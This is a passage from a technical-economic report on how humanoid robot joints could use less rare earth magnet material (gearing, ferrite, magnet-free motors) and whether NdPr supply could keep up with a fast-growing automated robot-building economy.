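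The rotor's apparent inertia only roughly triples, because the small rotor has much less inertia to begin with. Under the square law, giving the large motor a 75 to 1 gear would multiply its apparent inertia by 70. In an ideal case, halving a rotor's radius while keeping its length and magnet thickness cuts its torque to a quarter and its inertia to an eighth. The gear ratio must then quadruple to restore the torque, which multiplies the inertia by 16, so the inertia at the joint only doubles. A well-chosen small motor can do even better. *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes a cheap motor that has less apparent inertia than a common larger one, even though it needs a higher gear ratio.

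Friction is harder to solve. *Dynamic Multimodal Locomotion* (2023) reports that turning a joint from outside takes 1.3 newton-metres in Harpy, a legged research robot with strain-wave gears. The motor current reveals little about any weaker push. *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) describes how a robot with a 9 to 1 gear can estimate the force at its foot from the motor current alone. A highly geared joint usually needs a separate torque sensor, for which humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) uses a price of $1,000. Liao and colleagues add that lightly geared joints are easier to simulate accurately, which matters because many developers now train walking software in simulation before trying it on a robot.

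Every step also sends a shock through the leg. When the foot stops, the rotor's momentum has to pass through the gear teeth. Designers can put a spring between the gears and the limb to absorb the shock, as *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) explains, but the spring makes the joint slower to respond and harder to control.

These problems affect arms less because arms seldom hit the ground, and many already have high gear ratios. humanoid.guide gives typical ratios of 50:1 to 160:1 for arms and 5:1 to 10:1 for legs. Tesla's Optimus uses strain-wave gears and screw-driven linear actuators, which shows that high gearing can work for a whole humanoid. Most of the magnet material still to be saved is in the legs of quasi-direct-drive robots. By Alden's range, a highly geared robot would need about 2 kilograms of magnets, compared with 3.25 kilograms for an average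 one.

### Why a ferrite motor is not ten times heavier

Ferrite magnets consist mainly of iron oxide with strontium or barium. They are cheap and have been sold for decades, but their energy product is about a tenth that of NdFeB. Alden nevertheless expects ferrite motors to be only about 30 percent heavier for the same torque.

Switching to a weaker magnet reduces a motor's torque less than the drop in energy product suggests, partly because torque depends on the magnetic field in the gap between rotor and stator, while energy product grows with the square of the magnetisation. Proterial's *High-performance Ferrite Magnets NMF-12, 15 Series* (2024) lists a ferrite with 37 percent of the residual field of the rare earth magnet it replaces. The ferrite therefore has about 14 percent of the energy product, but a motor with the same layout would keep 37 percent of its field. The motor would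 have to be about 2.7 times as large to produce the same torque, close to the threefold increase that Astemo (2025), a Japanese maker of car parts, gives for a simple swap.

Motor designers can recover most of the rest by turning the magnets on edge, like the spokes of a wheel. Two neighbouring magnets then direct their fields into the wedge of iron between them, and the combined field leaves through the wedge's narrow outer face. In a rotor with p magnetic poles, the magnet faces can have at most p/π times the area of the poles they feed. Making up for a field only 37 percent as strong takes a factor of 2.7, so the rotor needs at least ten poles, and more if a shaft or hollow centre takes up space. The shaped iron between the magnets also produces some torque, because it tends to line up with the stator's field.

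Proterial simulated a car motor with ferrite magnets. It delivered the same 110 kilowatts as the rare earth version at the same maximum speed. Its magnets, a small part of the motor, weighed 1.7 times as much, and the whole motor was 1.4 times as long and 1.3 times as heavy. A prototype later produced more than 100 kilowatts, slightly less than the simulation predicted, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Proterial Builds Ferrite-Magnet Motor Prototype, Adds AI to Its Toolkit*. Astemo reports a 30 percent size increase for its 180-kilowatt ferrite motor, which it hopes to have in use around 2030.

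Alden's 30 percent therefore probably comes from car motors and may not apply to robots. Astemo's motor needs more current in its windings, so the company immerses them in cooling oil. Sealed robot joints rarely have such cooling, and according to humanoid.guide, heat limits joints more than the type of motor does. Ferrite, unlike NdFeB, also becomes easier to demagnetise as it gets colder, so a robot that works outdoors in winter would need thicker magnets.

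Proterial also simulated a ferrite motor that weighed no more than the rare earth one. It produced 105 kilowatts by running at up to 15,000 revolutions a minute instead of 10,000, which implies roughly two-thirds of the torque. In a robot, that motor would need a gear ratio about 1.5 times as high to deliver the same torque. A designer can therefore make a ferrite joint heavier, gear it more highly, or do some of both.

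The extra weight looks tolerable in large joints. IDTechEx estimates that actuators make up 56 percent of a humanoid's weight. If motors account for half of that, making them 30 percent heavier would add about 5 kilograms to a 60-kilogram robot. The legs would then need slightly stronger motors to carry this, which would add somewhat more weight.

Ferrite works much less well in the hands. Fingers generally use tiny motors with two or four poles and no iron in their windings, so the p/π limit allows almost no concentration of the field. A ferrite motor with 37 percent of the field needs 2.7 times the current for the same torque and produces more than seven times the heat. It could instead be 2.7 times as large, but a finger or palm has little room for that. Alden points out that the hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so a manufacturer could keep NdFeB there and use ferrite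 elsewhere.

Designers can also combine ferrite and NdFeB magnets in one motor. Ames National Laboratory's *Hybrid rotor multiple magnets (HRMM) design for traction motors* describes a version of the 2010 Toyota Prius motor in which ferrite replaces half the NdFeB, with comparable torque at each speed. This is still a research design, but it would suit a joint slightly too small for a ferrite-only motor.

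### Iron nitride, manganese magnets and tetrataenite

A better magnet would need both high magnetisation and a strong tie to one axis. Fischbacher and colleagues express the balance between them as a hardness parameter:

κ = √(K / μ₀Ms²)

To reach its full energy product, a magnet must resist an opposing field of at least half its own magnetisation. If defects reduce its resistance to a quarter of the ideal value, κ must be more than 1. The table applies this test to several materials. The NdFeB figures follow from Fischbacher and colleagues' values, and the others from typical values in the materials literature, which vary considerably for iron nitride.

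| Material | Magnetisation (tesla) | Highest possible energy product (kJ/m³) | Hardness κ | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NdFeB | 1.61 | 516 | 1.4 | On sale |
| Ferrite | 0.48 | 46 | 1.4 | On sale |
| Manganese-bismuth | 0.73 | 106 | 1.5 | Laboratory |
| Manganese-aluminium | 0.75 | 112 | 1.9 | Laboratory |
| Tetrataenite (iron-nickel) | 1.6 | about 510 | 0.7 to 0.8 | Laboratory |
| Iron nitride | about 2.3 | about 1,050 | 0.5 | Pilot production |

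Manganese magnets resist demagnetisation well enough, but even a perfect one would have only about a fifth of the energy product of NdFeB. They could replace ferrite in a motor that needs to be a little smaller. Iron nitride and tetrataenite produce strong fields but lose their magnetisation too easily for robot joints, where a stalled motor carrying its peak current exposes its magnets to a strong opposing field.

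Iron nitride is the closest of these to large-scale production. It contains only iron and nitrogen, but it breaks down at a little over 200°C, so manufacturers can't sinter it as they do NdFeB. The American company Niron Magnetics began raising the steel frame of a factory in Sartell, Minnesota, in September 2026, according to its *News & Press*. Honda invested in Niron that month. In August, Niron had received a $150 million loan from a Native American community and a conditional commitment of the same size from the US Department of War. It is also developing motors with Bimotal, a motor company whose robotics customers are looking for designs without scarce rare earths. This is good evidence of demand, but investment and prototypes are weaker evidence that the magnets can survive in a heavily loaded joint.

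Tetrataenite, a mineral found in meteorites, has alternating layers of iron and nickel atoms. These layers form only below about 320°C, where atoms in a solid hardly move. Meteorites cooled so slowly that the layers had millions of years to form. Simulations by Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that tetrataenite could be an excellent magnet if someone could make it with the right grain structure.

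The same simulations favour a family of magnets that still contain rare earths, but in smaller amounts. In their crystal structure, known as ThMn₁₂, one atom in 13 is a rare earth, compared with two in 17 in Nd₂Fe₁₄B, a reduction of about a third. These magnets are also still at the laboratory stage.

### Motors without magnets

Three kinds of motor without permanent magnets are on sale for cars or industry. In an induction motor, the stator's changing field drives currents through metal bars in the rotor, which makes the rotor act as a magnet. A wound-rotor motor sends current into coils on the rotor. Most use sliding contacts, but the German company ZF has developed one that transfers the energy without contact inside the rotor shaft, according to Autocar Professional's *ZF develops magnet-free compact electric motor* (2023). A reluctance motor has only shaped iron in its rotor, which turns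 to line up with the stator's field.

All of them need current to create a field that a permanent magnet provides for nothing. How much this matters depends on the width of the magnetic poles. The current that makes the field has to push it across the air gap, and each pole needs the same amount whether it is wide or narrow. The current that makes torque is spread around the rotor, so a narrow pole has little of it. The quasi-direct-drive knee motor described earlier has a rotor 12 centimetres across and carries 25,000 amperes per metre. With 40 poles, each is 9.4 millimetres wide and has about

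25,000 A/m × 0.0094 m ≈ 240 A

for torque. Driving a field of 0.8 tesla across a gap of 0.3 millimetres takes about 190 amperes more. Heat rises with the square of each current, so the motor would produce roughly 60 percent more heat while holding its full load. At half load it would produce more than three times as much as the magnet motor, even if the controller balanced the two currents as well as possible.

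A car motor might have poles 6 centimetres wide that carry 80,000 amperes per metre of width, or 4,800 amperes per pole. Producing the field across a 0.7 millimetre gap takes about 450 amperes, which adds only about 1 percent to the heat at full torque. This is probably the main reason carmakers can do without magnets more easily than robot makers. A robot designer could choose fewer, wider poles, but each would carry more magnetic field and need thicker iron behind it, making the joint heavier.

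A brake or a self-locking screw would let the robot hold a pose without current. humanoid.guide describes mass-produced hands that keep their grip this way, but such hands cannot sense how hard they are gripping. A leg built this way could not yield on landing.

Reluctance motors can be much heavier than permanent-magnet motors for the same torque. Liao and colleagues' largest actuator delivers 80 newton-metres per kilogram at its peak and 34 continuously, including the gears. Dividing the continuous figure by the gear ratio gives 3.8 newton-metres of motor torque per kilogram. The smallest of ABB's industrial reluctance motors, which range from 0.75 to 450 kilowatts, produces 4.8 newton-metres at 1,500 turns a minute. Motors of that size typically weigh more than 10 kilograms, which gives less than 0.5 newton-metres per kilogram. ABB designed the motor for efficiency and a long life in factories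 rather than low weight, so the comparison is unfair to it. But humanoid.guide concludes that permanent-magnet motors have beaten induction and reluctance motors outright in humanoid joints. Factory arms could more easily use heavier motors in their bases, which don't have to move.

Magnet-free motors also need more copper. Astemo notes that induction and wound-rotor motors carry large amounts of it on the rotor. If the rotor needed as much as the stator, a humanoid would contain about 5.3 kilograms more copper. For 100 million robots a year, that would be 530,000 tonnes, or about 2 percent of world mine output. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* warns about this extra demand, but finding the copper would be a much smaller problem than finding twice as much NdPr.

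Hydraulic robots don't need motors in their joints. An electric pump pressurises oil, and valves direct it to cylinders that push the limbs. At 20 megapascals, a 2-square-centimetre piston pushes with 4,000 newtons, which gives 200 newton-metres on a 5-centimetre lever. Closing the valve holds the pose with almost no energy. One pump motor could supply the whole body, so the robot would need few magnets or none. But controlling flow through valves wastes energy, and hoses and seals can leak. Now that Boston Dynamics has given up its hydraulic Atlas, only two companies still pursue fluid-powered robots, according to humanoid.guide. One of them, Sanctuary AI, uses hydraulics in its robots' hands.

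### Cars and chip factories

Robot makers would also benefit if other industries stopped using rare earth magnets. According to Alden, a third of the battery-electric cars sold in 2025 had no NdFeB drive motors. Renault's Megane E-Tech and several BMW models use wound rotors (evlife.world, *Tesla’s Cybercab motor drops rare earth metals without losing range*).

Tesla says that its Cybercab motor contains no rare earths and gives the car the same range. An engineer cited by EVwire believes that the motor uses ferrite magnets, arranged to concentrate the field on one side, and runs at more than 15,000 turns a minute. That would match the high-speed option that Proterial simulated.

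In 2025 Musk said that Tesla's cars did not, "on the whole," need rare earth magnets, but that the arms of its Optimus robot did, because their motors have to work in a small space without overheating, according to Fortune. His claim about cars is surprising, since Tesla switched from induction motors to permanent magnet motors with the Model 3 and only announced in 2023 that it would try to remove the rare earths, according to Electrek.

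If every electric car switched to drive motors without rare earths, this would free about 7,600 tonnes of NdPr a year, enough for 8 million average humanoids. It would also free enough heavy rare earths for about 26 million, so the switch would help most with the metals that robot makers can most easily avoid. The NdPr would nearly cover the 10 million humanoids that Bank of America forecasts for 2035, but only a small part of what 100 million would need. Carmakers take years to change a motor, so they could not free much material in a sudden shortage.

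TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, is also looking for alternatives. It has asked suppliers whether they could use motors without rare earths in factory-automation equipment, according to an October 2026 Reuters report cited in China Economic Review's *TSMC seeks alternative to rare earths* (2026). One of the three executives who described the plan said that TSMC feared an interruption in supplies from China. The talks are at an early stage and have not led to large-scale use, according to Newtalk's *路透：台積電探尋稀土零組件替代方案 防中國管制衝擊* (2026). The equipment probably contains too little magnet material for a switch to affect world supply. But much of it is stationary, so extra motor weight matters less, and TSMC's orders could pay for the development of precise motors that robot makers might later adapt.

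### Combining the savings

The savings multiply when a robot maker combines several of these options. The table starts from Alden's average humanoid and changes one thing at a time. It assumes that magnets without dysprosium contain 30 percent NdPr, and that the hands and other small joints hold 15 percent of the remaining magnets.

| Design | NdFeB magnet per robot | NdPr per robot | Robots a year from 2025's NdPr use |
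|---|---|---|---|
| Alden's average | 3.25 kg | 0.92 kg | 100 million |
| No dysprosium or terbium | 3.25 kg | 0.98 kg | 95 million |
| Also high gear ratios | 2.0 kg | 0.60 kg | 155 million |
| Also ferrite in all but the small joints | 0.3 kg | 0.09 kg | 1 billion |

The last row depends heavily on the 15 percent assumption. If small joints held 30 percent of the magnets, the number would be around 500 million. The row also combines high gearing with ferrite magnets, which can conflict because a highly geared joint is already slow. Its designer has less room to compensate for weak magnets by adding more gearing, and may have to accept a heavier motor.

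Robot makers have little reason to build such a robot today. It would use about $115 less NdPr oxide than the average design, at the mid-2026 price, but weigh several kilograms more. A tenfold rise in price might justify the redesign. A manufacturer that could not buy the magnets at any price would have to switch much sooner. The easiest precaution is to test ferrite motors in the hips, knees and shoulders while NdFeB is still available. These joints contain most of the magnet material and have the most room for a larger motor.

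## Could metal supply keep pace with robots that build more robots?

If humanoid production doubled every year from its present level, robots would need the world's entire NdPr supply by about 2038, assuming that supply kept growing at 6 percent a year. Using a third as much magnet in each robot would delay that by only two years. Researchers who calculate that a fully automated economy could double in size about once a year treat ore as a minor cost, which is reasonable for iron and copper, but they do not track rare earths separately. Whether rare earth supply could keep up depends mostly on how early somebody starts building mines and how readily robot makers change their motors.

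### The robot-building loop

Today, a company that wants more factories also needs more workers, which it can't manufacture. If robots could do all the physical work behind a robot, including the mining, smelting and construction, a growing share of output could go into making more robots and factories. The network of factories would reproduce itself as a whole, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how fast this loop could run with today's physical technology and plenty of capable AI to control the machines.

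The first estimate compares what factories produce in a year with what their buildings and machines are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half their physical capital, so factories could in principle reproduce themselves in two years. Running them day and night under better management might shorten that to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 of work a year and so earns its own price in five months. To double at that pace, the robots would also have to build new factories within weeks. Allowing for construction time lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI engineers shorten it to about one.

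In a rough note, Forethought expects the first doublings to take "a few years" in practice. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

### Binder's input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, worked from much more detailed data. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each sector owns and how fast it wears out. Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay the same. The greatest possible growth rate g, with all output reinvested, then follows from a balance between what the economy makes and what it needs:

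x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the output of every sector. Ax is the material and parts that the sectors use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the equipment added so that every sector can grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest g that allows this balance and the mix of industries that achieves it.

An economy with only one sector shows how this works. Suppose that a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of wear, and requires 75 cents' worth of equipment. The remaining 45 cents go into new equipment, so

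g = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 per year

and output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2 years. Binder's result for the actual tables, with free labour and factories as busy as they are now, is close to this at 0.61. The table shows how the doubling time changes as the calculation becomes more realistic and as factories run for more of the week.

| Assumptions, added one after another | Factories staffed around the clock | Factories that never stop |
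|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.82 years | 0.50 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.88 years | 0.55 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.99 years | 0.58 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 years | 0.73 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the two columns, doubling in roughly 0.75 to 1.2 years before consumption is subtracted. Robot making has little effect on the doubling time. It accounts for only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries, compared with 17 percent for machinery and 20 percent for construction. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets producers change their methods, for example by doing without offices and building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight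 months, though Binder did not recalculate the effect of poorer ores for this case.

These are upper limits on growth under stated assumptions, mainly that robots can do everything. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that the analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, and the same caution applies to any estimate of metal demand that assumes a yearly doubling.

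### Poorer ores and one scarce element

Miners usually take the best ore first, so a fast-growing economy would have to dig up more rock for each tonne of metal. To test how much this matters, Binder multiplies the equipment that mining needs per unit of output and recalculates the growth rate. The growth rate is 0.788 a year with no increase in the equipment needed.

| Type of mining | Twice the equipment | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
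|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |

As ores get poorer, mining a tonne of metal takes more equipment, but the realistic increases are fairly small. Average copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent metal in 1900 to 0.5 percent now. Building a second economy of today's size would bring the poorest ore in use down to about 0.37 percent, and building one ten times as large would bring it down to 0.15 percent. Equipment needs rise roughly in proportion to the rock moved, so mining would need about 1.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper in the first case and 3.3 times in the second. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times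 as much energy. Until ores get that poor, metal depletion lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains that the effect is small because mining makes up only about 1 percent of output.

This test has no row for rare earths, which apparently belong to the group with iron, gold and silver. But an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion* names dysprosium as the rare earth most likely to cause trouble. Binder answers the balance problem by suggesting that a fully automated economy would mine enough ore to meet its dysprosium needs and store or throw away the other rare earths. It would have to process 50 to 100 kilograms of mixed oxide for each kilogram of dysprosium. At $10 per kilogram of oxide, this would cost $500 to $1,000 per kilogram of dysprosium, or about $30 to $60 for an average humanoid.

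The cost is easily bearable, but the calculation doesn't show whether the metal would arrive in time. A table in dollars counts a dollar of "other ore" as the same input whether it is iron or dysprosium, and lets the whole group expand together. Suppose instead that dysprosium had its own sector, that this sector could grow by only 6 percent a year, and that every product always needed the same amount of dysprosium. The entire economy could then grow by only 6 percent a year, because steady growth requires all essential sectors to expand at the same rate. This model would be just as artificial, because it allows no change of design. Robot makers can already leave out dysprosium, and they can replace most of the NdPr with ferrite if they accept heavier joints. How fast they could switch matters more to the outcome than the price of ore.

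### From today's economy to a fast-growing one

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to start doubling every year. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to reach that growth rate while keeping people's consumption at today's level. The calculation uses 71 broader sectors because the full tables are too slow to solve. Output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months because both start small. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly. With plausible delays and savings, they take four to five years to double, then a little over two years to double again. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for reuse saves a few months at best, since most are houses or still serve people's needs.

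In the model, about 20 million robots are in use around year four and hundreds of millions by year eight if factories run around the clock. As a check, Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that factories could plausibly build 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. At Alden's figure of 0.92 kilograms of NdPr per robot, building that many would take 5 to 15 percent of the amount of NdPr the world used in 2025, which would be hard but not impossible to find.

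Robots would strain the supply of NdPr a few years later. If the stock doubles every year from 20 million in year four, it reaches 320 million in year eight, and factories build 160 million of those robots that year. The new robots would need 147,000 tonnes of NdPr, 1.6 times the world's use in 2025. If year one were 2027 and supply grew by 6 percent a year, robots would need 94 percent of all NdPr in year eight and far more than all of it in year nine.

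The transition model also holds net exports constant, so all additional production must come from American plants. This assumption is cautious for steel or machine tools but very generous for magnets. The tables include magnets in a larger group of manufactured goods, and American output of that group can grow from its existing base, but American factories supplied less than 1 percent of the country's demand for the main type of rare earth magnet in 2025.

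### When would robots need all the NdPr?

A simpler calculation starts from the humanoids that companies actually build. They shipped 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, and a fourth quarter of 22,000 would bring the year to 60,000. At 0.92 kilograms each, these contain 55 tonnes of NdPr. Total supply in 2026 is about 98,600 tonnes of metal if it grew by 6 percent from 2025. If robot production doubles every year and supply grows at a rate s, the two become equal after

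t = ln(98,600 ÷ 55) ÷ ln(2 ÷ (1 + s))

years. At 6 percent growth this gives 11.8 years, so robots would need more than the entire supply in 2038. The table repeats the calculation for faster growth and for robots with a third of the magnet mass.

| Yearly growth of NdPr supply | Average robot, 0.92 kg of NdPr | Robot with 0.31 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 2038 | 2040 |
| 12 percent | 2039 | 2041 |
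| 42 percent | 2048 | 2052 |

The 6 percent annual growth rate is what S&P Global expects for demand, and the 12 percent rate is twice that. The 42 percent rate is its projection for refineries outside China between 2025 and 2030. The whole industry could not grow that fast until 2048. It would use up the NdPr in today's reserves by about 2037, and in that year it would produce 4.7 million tonnes, while humanoids would need 113,000 tonnes. Nobody would pay for mines that produced so much more than customers needed.

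Using less metal in each robot delays the crossing only modestly if robot production doubles every year. If supply grows 6 percent a year, halving the NdPr in each robot delays the crossing by 13 months, and cutting it to a third delays it by about 21 months. The most frugal design, with high gear ratios and ferrite in all but the small joints, contains about 0.09 kilograms of NdPr and delays the crossing by nearly four years, to 2042, when factories would be building 3.9 billion robots a year. A few years of delay could therefore be enough to keep magnets from becoming the limit, since demand for robots or the supply of electricity might well stop the doubling first.

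All of these dates are for a scenario in which robots eventually take every tonne. The next table shows how fast total supply would have to grow to satisfy everyone if other buyers keep increasing their use by 5 percent a year.

| Year | Humanoids built | NdPr for humanoids (tonnes) | NdPr for all uses (tonnes) | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 million | 900 | 121,000 | 5% |
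| 2032 | 4 million | 3,500 | 136,000 | 6% |
| 2034 | 15 million | 14,000 | 160,000 | 10% |
| 2035 | 31 million | 28,000 | 181,000 | 13% |
| 2036 | 61 million | 57,000 | 217,000 | 20% |
| 2037 | 123 million | 113,000 | 282,000 | 30% |
| 2038 | 246 million | 226,000 | 403,000 | 43% |

Until about 2033 the industry could keep up by growing 8 percent a year, as it has since 2015. By 2036 it would have to grow by a fifth in a single year. By 2038 the industry worldwide would have to grow as fast as S&P Global projects for a few subsidised newcomers, which would be impossible.

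The starting figure is fairly reliable, and doubling every year matches current forecasts until 2030, when it gives about a million humanoids. After that it gives much higher numbers than the forecasts do. Bank of America expects 10 million in 2035, a third of the number in the table. Growth could also be faster at first, since production in 2026 will probably be nearly four times what it was in 2025. Each further year of quadrupling would bring the crossing forward by about a year.

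### Outbidding cars and fridges

Robot makers would not have to wait for new mines if they could outbid other industries for metal. The 1.07 kilograms of NdPr oxide needed for an average humanoid cost $128 at the mid-2026 price. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 and does about $260,000 of work a year, based on $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours. Such a robot pays for itself in six weeks. If NdPr became a hundred times as expensive, the robot would cost about $42,700 and pay for itself in eight and a half weeks.

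The $260,000 figure is optimistic because the robot may not work as well as a person, and hourly pay may fall below $30 once hundreds of millions of robots are working. But even if the work were worth only a tenth as much, the robot built at the hundredfold metal price would still be an excellent investment, recovering its cost in about 20 months.

Few other buyers could pay that price. A battery-electric car with 1.8 kilograms of magnet in its drive motor needs about half a kilogram of oxide, so its cost would rise by more than $6,000, and carmakers would turn to wound rotors or ferrite. If a fridge's compressor contains 100 grams of magnet, the increase would be about $400, and the manufacturer would go back to an induction motor. But a pair of headphones with 2 grams of magnet would cost only about $8 more, which many customers would accept. Robots would therefore get most of the metal,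 but not all of it.

Binder expects the same competition throughout the supply chain, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers and the prices of physical goods rising at first. Robotics used about 4 percent of the NdPr supply in 2025. If robot makers outbid all other users for the rest, about 89,000 tonnes, they would have enough for 97 million humanoids a year. Carmakers' whole share, including what goes into ordinary hybrids and small motors, would be enough for 25 million.

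These amounts would last only a few years in an economy that doubles every year. If robot makers could obtain only a tenth of supply, they would reach their limit in 2035 instead of 2038. Outbidding all other buyers would therefore delay the limit by about three years, which is still useful because a mine started in that time may open before the limit is reached.

High prices can quickly redirect existing metal, since a refiner can send the same oxide to a different customer. They do much less to shorten the time it takes to bring a new plant into production. They can pay for more drilling rigs, extra shifts and several pilot plants at once, but they don't make a regulator approve a waste dam sooner, and a separation chain still has to fill with metal before it yields a pure product.

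### Land, ore and energy

Economists would expect cheap labour to make the other inputs used with it more valuable. Once robots are plentiful, companies will compete for land, ore and energy, raising their prices until they limit growth. Critics of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate have made this objection, adding that mines take far longer to open than the doubling times under discussion. On this view, the estimate shows how fast robots could multiply if materials were always available.

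Davidson replies that the estimate already includes the cost of materials. It compares the value of physical capital with the value that capital adds in a year, including through mining. When raw material prices rose in the past, people found new deposits and used less, so anyone who expects scarcity to limit growth this time needs to explain why. Davidson also rejects the idea that if a mine takes three years to build, the economy can double only every three years. Builders could start enough mines to multiply capacity by eight in each three-year cycle, so output could still double every year on average.

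The arithmetic of the reply is correct, and a formula for delays supports it. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers an economy in which new equipment starts work only after a delay of τ years. If it would grow at a rate a without the delay, its actual growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

At a growth rate of 0.79 per year, an economy's output doubles every 0.88 years. If every machine and building took three years to become useful, output would double every 2.2 years, and with an eight-year delay, every 3.8 years. Long delays slow growth without stopping it, and rare earth mines are a tiny part of an economy's equipment.

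But the reply requires miners to build mines before the demand exists. In the yearly-doubling example, humanoids need 226,000 tonnes of NdPr in 2038. If a mine takes three years to build, miners have to start in 2035, when humanoids use about a sixth of all NdPr and the trend is obvious. If it takes the present average of eight years, they have to start in 2030, when humanoids use less than 1 percent. A company would then have to borrow money to multiply its output while it had few buyers, and lenders remember Molycorp's bankruptcy. A planner who knew that the doubling would continue could order the mines in time, but private investors would probably start late, and the shortage would last roughly as long as the mines took to build.

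Energy supply would limit growth more than ore supply would. Binder finds that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries at expected 2030 costs would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45. Switching to nuclear power instead would lower it to 0.50. Either change would slow growth more than a twentyfold increase in the cost of mining copper or iron would.

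Forethought also expects energy, not raw materials, to set the final limit on the number of robots. It calculates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids as efficient as human bodies. With present magnets, they would contain about 6,000 times the NdPr in today's reserves. The claim can hold only if robots stop using rare earths before reaching that number, or if miners extract them from common rock at a far higher cost. Binder has likewise argued, in a podcast for Forethought, that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. This is convincing for elements that have substitutes, but each substitution takes time and makes the robot somewhat heavier or slower.

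### What robots could speed up

Robots could shorten construction more than any other part of mining and refining. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robots working around the clock could build large plants in three to six months. They could also drill test holes day and night, drive the trucks, and run many small pilot plants side by side on samples from the same deposit.

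Some of the longest waits are for metal and magnet-making equipment. The length of a wait usually depends on how many orders are ahead in the queue, and the machine itself may take only months to make. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore excludes time spent in queues from the delays it gives for aircraft, ships and transformers. If robots built more of the factories that make magnet equipment, the queues could disappear within a few years.

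AI could help with skills that are scarce outside China, and automated laboratories could quickly collect much of the data that refiners need on each ore. Good simulations might also prevent the design faults that have delayed new plants by years. Old products are another source of metal. If world use of NdPr has grown by 8 percent a year, the total over the past fifteen years is around 860,000 tonnes. A third of that becomes factory scrap, which goes back into new magnets, so products made in that time would contain up to 570,000 tonnes, enough for about 600 million humanoids. Recyclers recover little of this now, partly because somebody has to take each motor apart. Robots could do that work cheaply, but even recovering all of the metal would gain only about a year in the example above.

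Other steps take a minimum amount of time. Concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure. Leaching solution has to seep through a hillside of clay, at a speed that depends on the clay. A separation chain fills with metal only as fast as the ore supplies it, unless the operator adds metal from another plant, which takes that metal off the market. Endurance tests on magnets can't be sped up much either.

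Binder's fastest case assumes that automation cuts the start-up time of mines, refineries and metal plants to about a third, and that permits take no time. The faster start-up is plausible for many steps. Eliminating permit delays is a political choice, and people who live downstream of a rare earth mine have good reasons to oppose it. Without faster permits, robots would save a few years on a new mine, but permitting would still take several more. Expansions of existing mines need fewer new approvals, so they would probably supply most of the early growth.

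If the number of robots doubles every year, each year that robots and governments cut from the time it takes to open a mine halves the capacity that miners must start ahead of demand. To keep pace, a mining industry that serves only robots would have to begin work on 256 times its present capacity if mines took eight years to open, but only four times if they took two.

### Inside and outside China

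Robots building more robots in China would start with almost the whole supply chain from ore to magnet. Chinese industry is the first user of about 86 percent of the world's NdPr, or 80,000 tonnes a year, enough for 87 million humanoids. Products sold inside China contain only 62 percent of the world's NdPr, so China could keep the difference at home, enough for about 24 million humanoids a year, without closing its own car factories.

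Refineries beyond Chinese control made 8,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide in 2025. If China cut off all supplies, that would be enough for about 7.5 million humanoids a year, but only if every other user gave up its share. Magnet factories would be a tighter limit, since those outside China make perhaps 13,000 to 19,000 tonnes of sintered magnets a year, enough for 4 to 6 million humanoids.

The difference between 87 million and 7.5 million is about three and a half doublings, so a loop without Chinese supplies would reach its limit about three and a half years earlier. By 2030 the gap could shrink to about one doubling, if plants outside China produce the 46,000 tonnes of oxide that S&P Global expects and Chinese use stays the same. Magnet making would also need to catch up, because the new plants that the IEA counts would bring capacity outside China to only enough for about 22 million humanoids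 in 2035. Magnet plants take about two years to build, so this shortfall is easier to close than one in mining.

The Chinese government could probably direct metal and land to robot factories faster than most other governments could. It already sets mining and separation quotas, and it can order a refinery to serve one customer before another. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Rare earth mining is a likely example, since permits and local opposition cause much of the delay elsewhere. But democracies have suspended normal procedures in wartime, and a democratic government that saw a rival's industry doubling every year might do the same.

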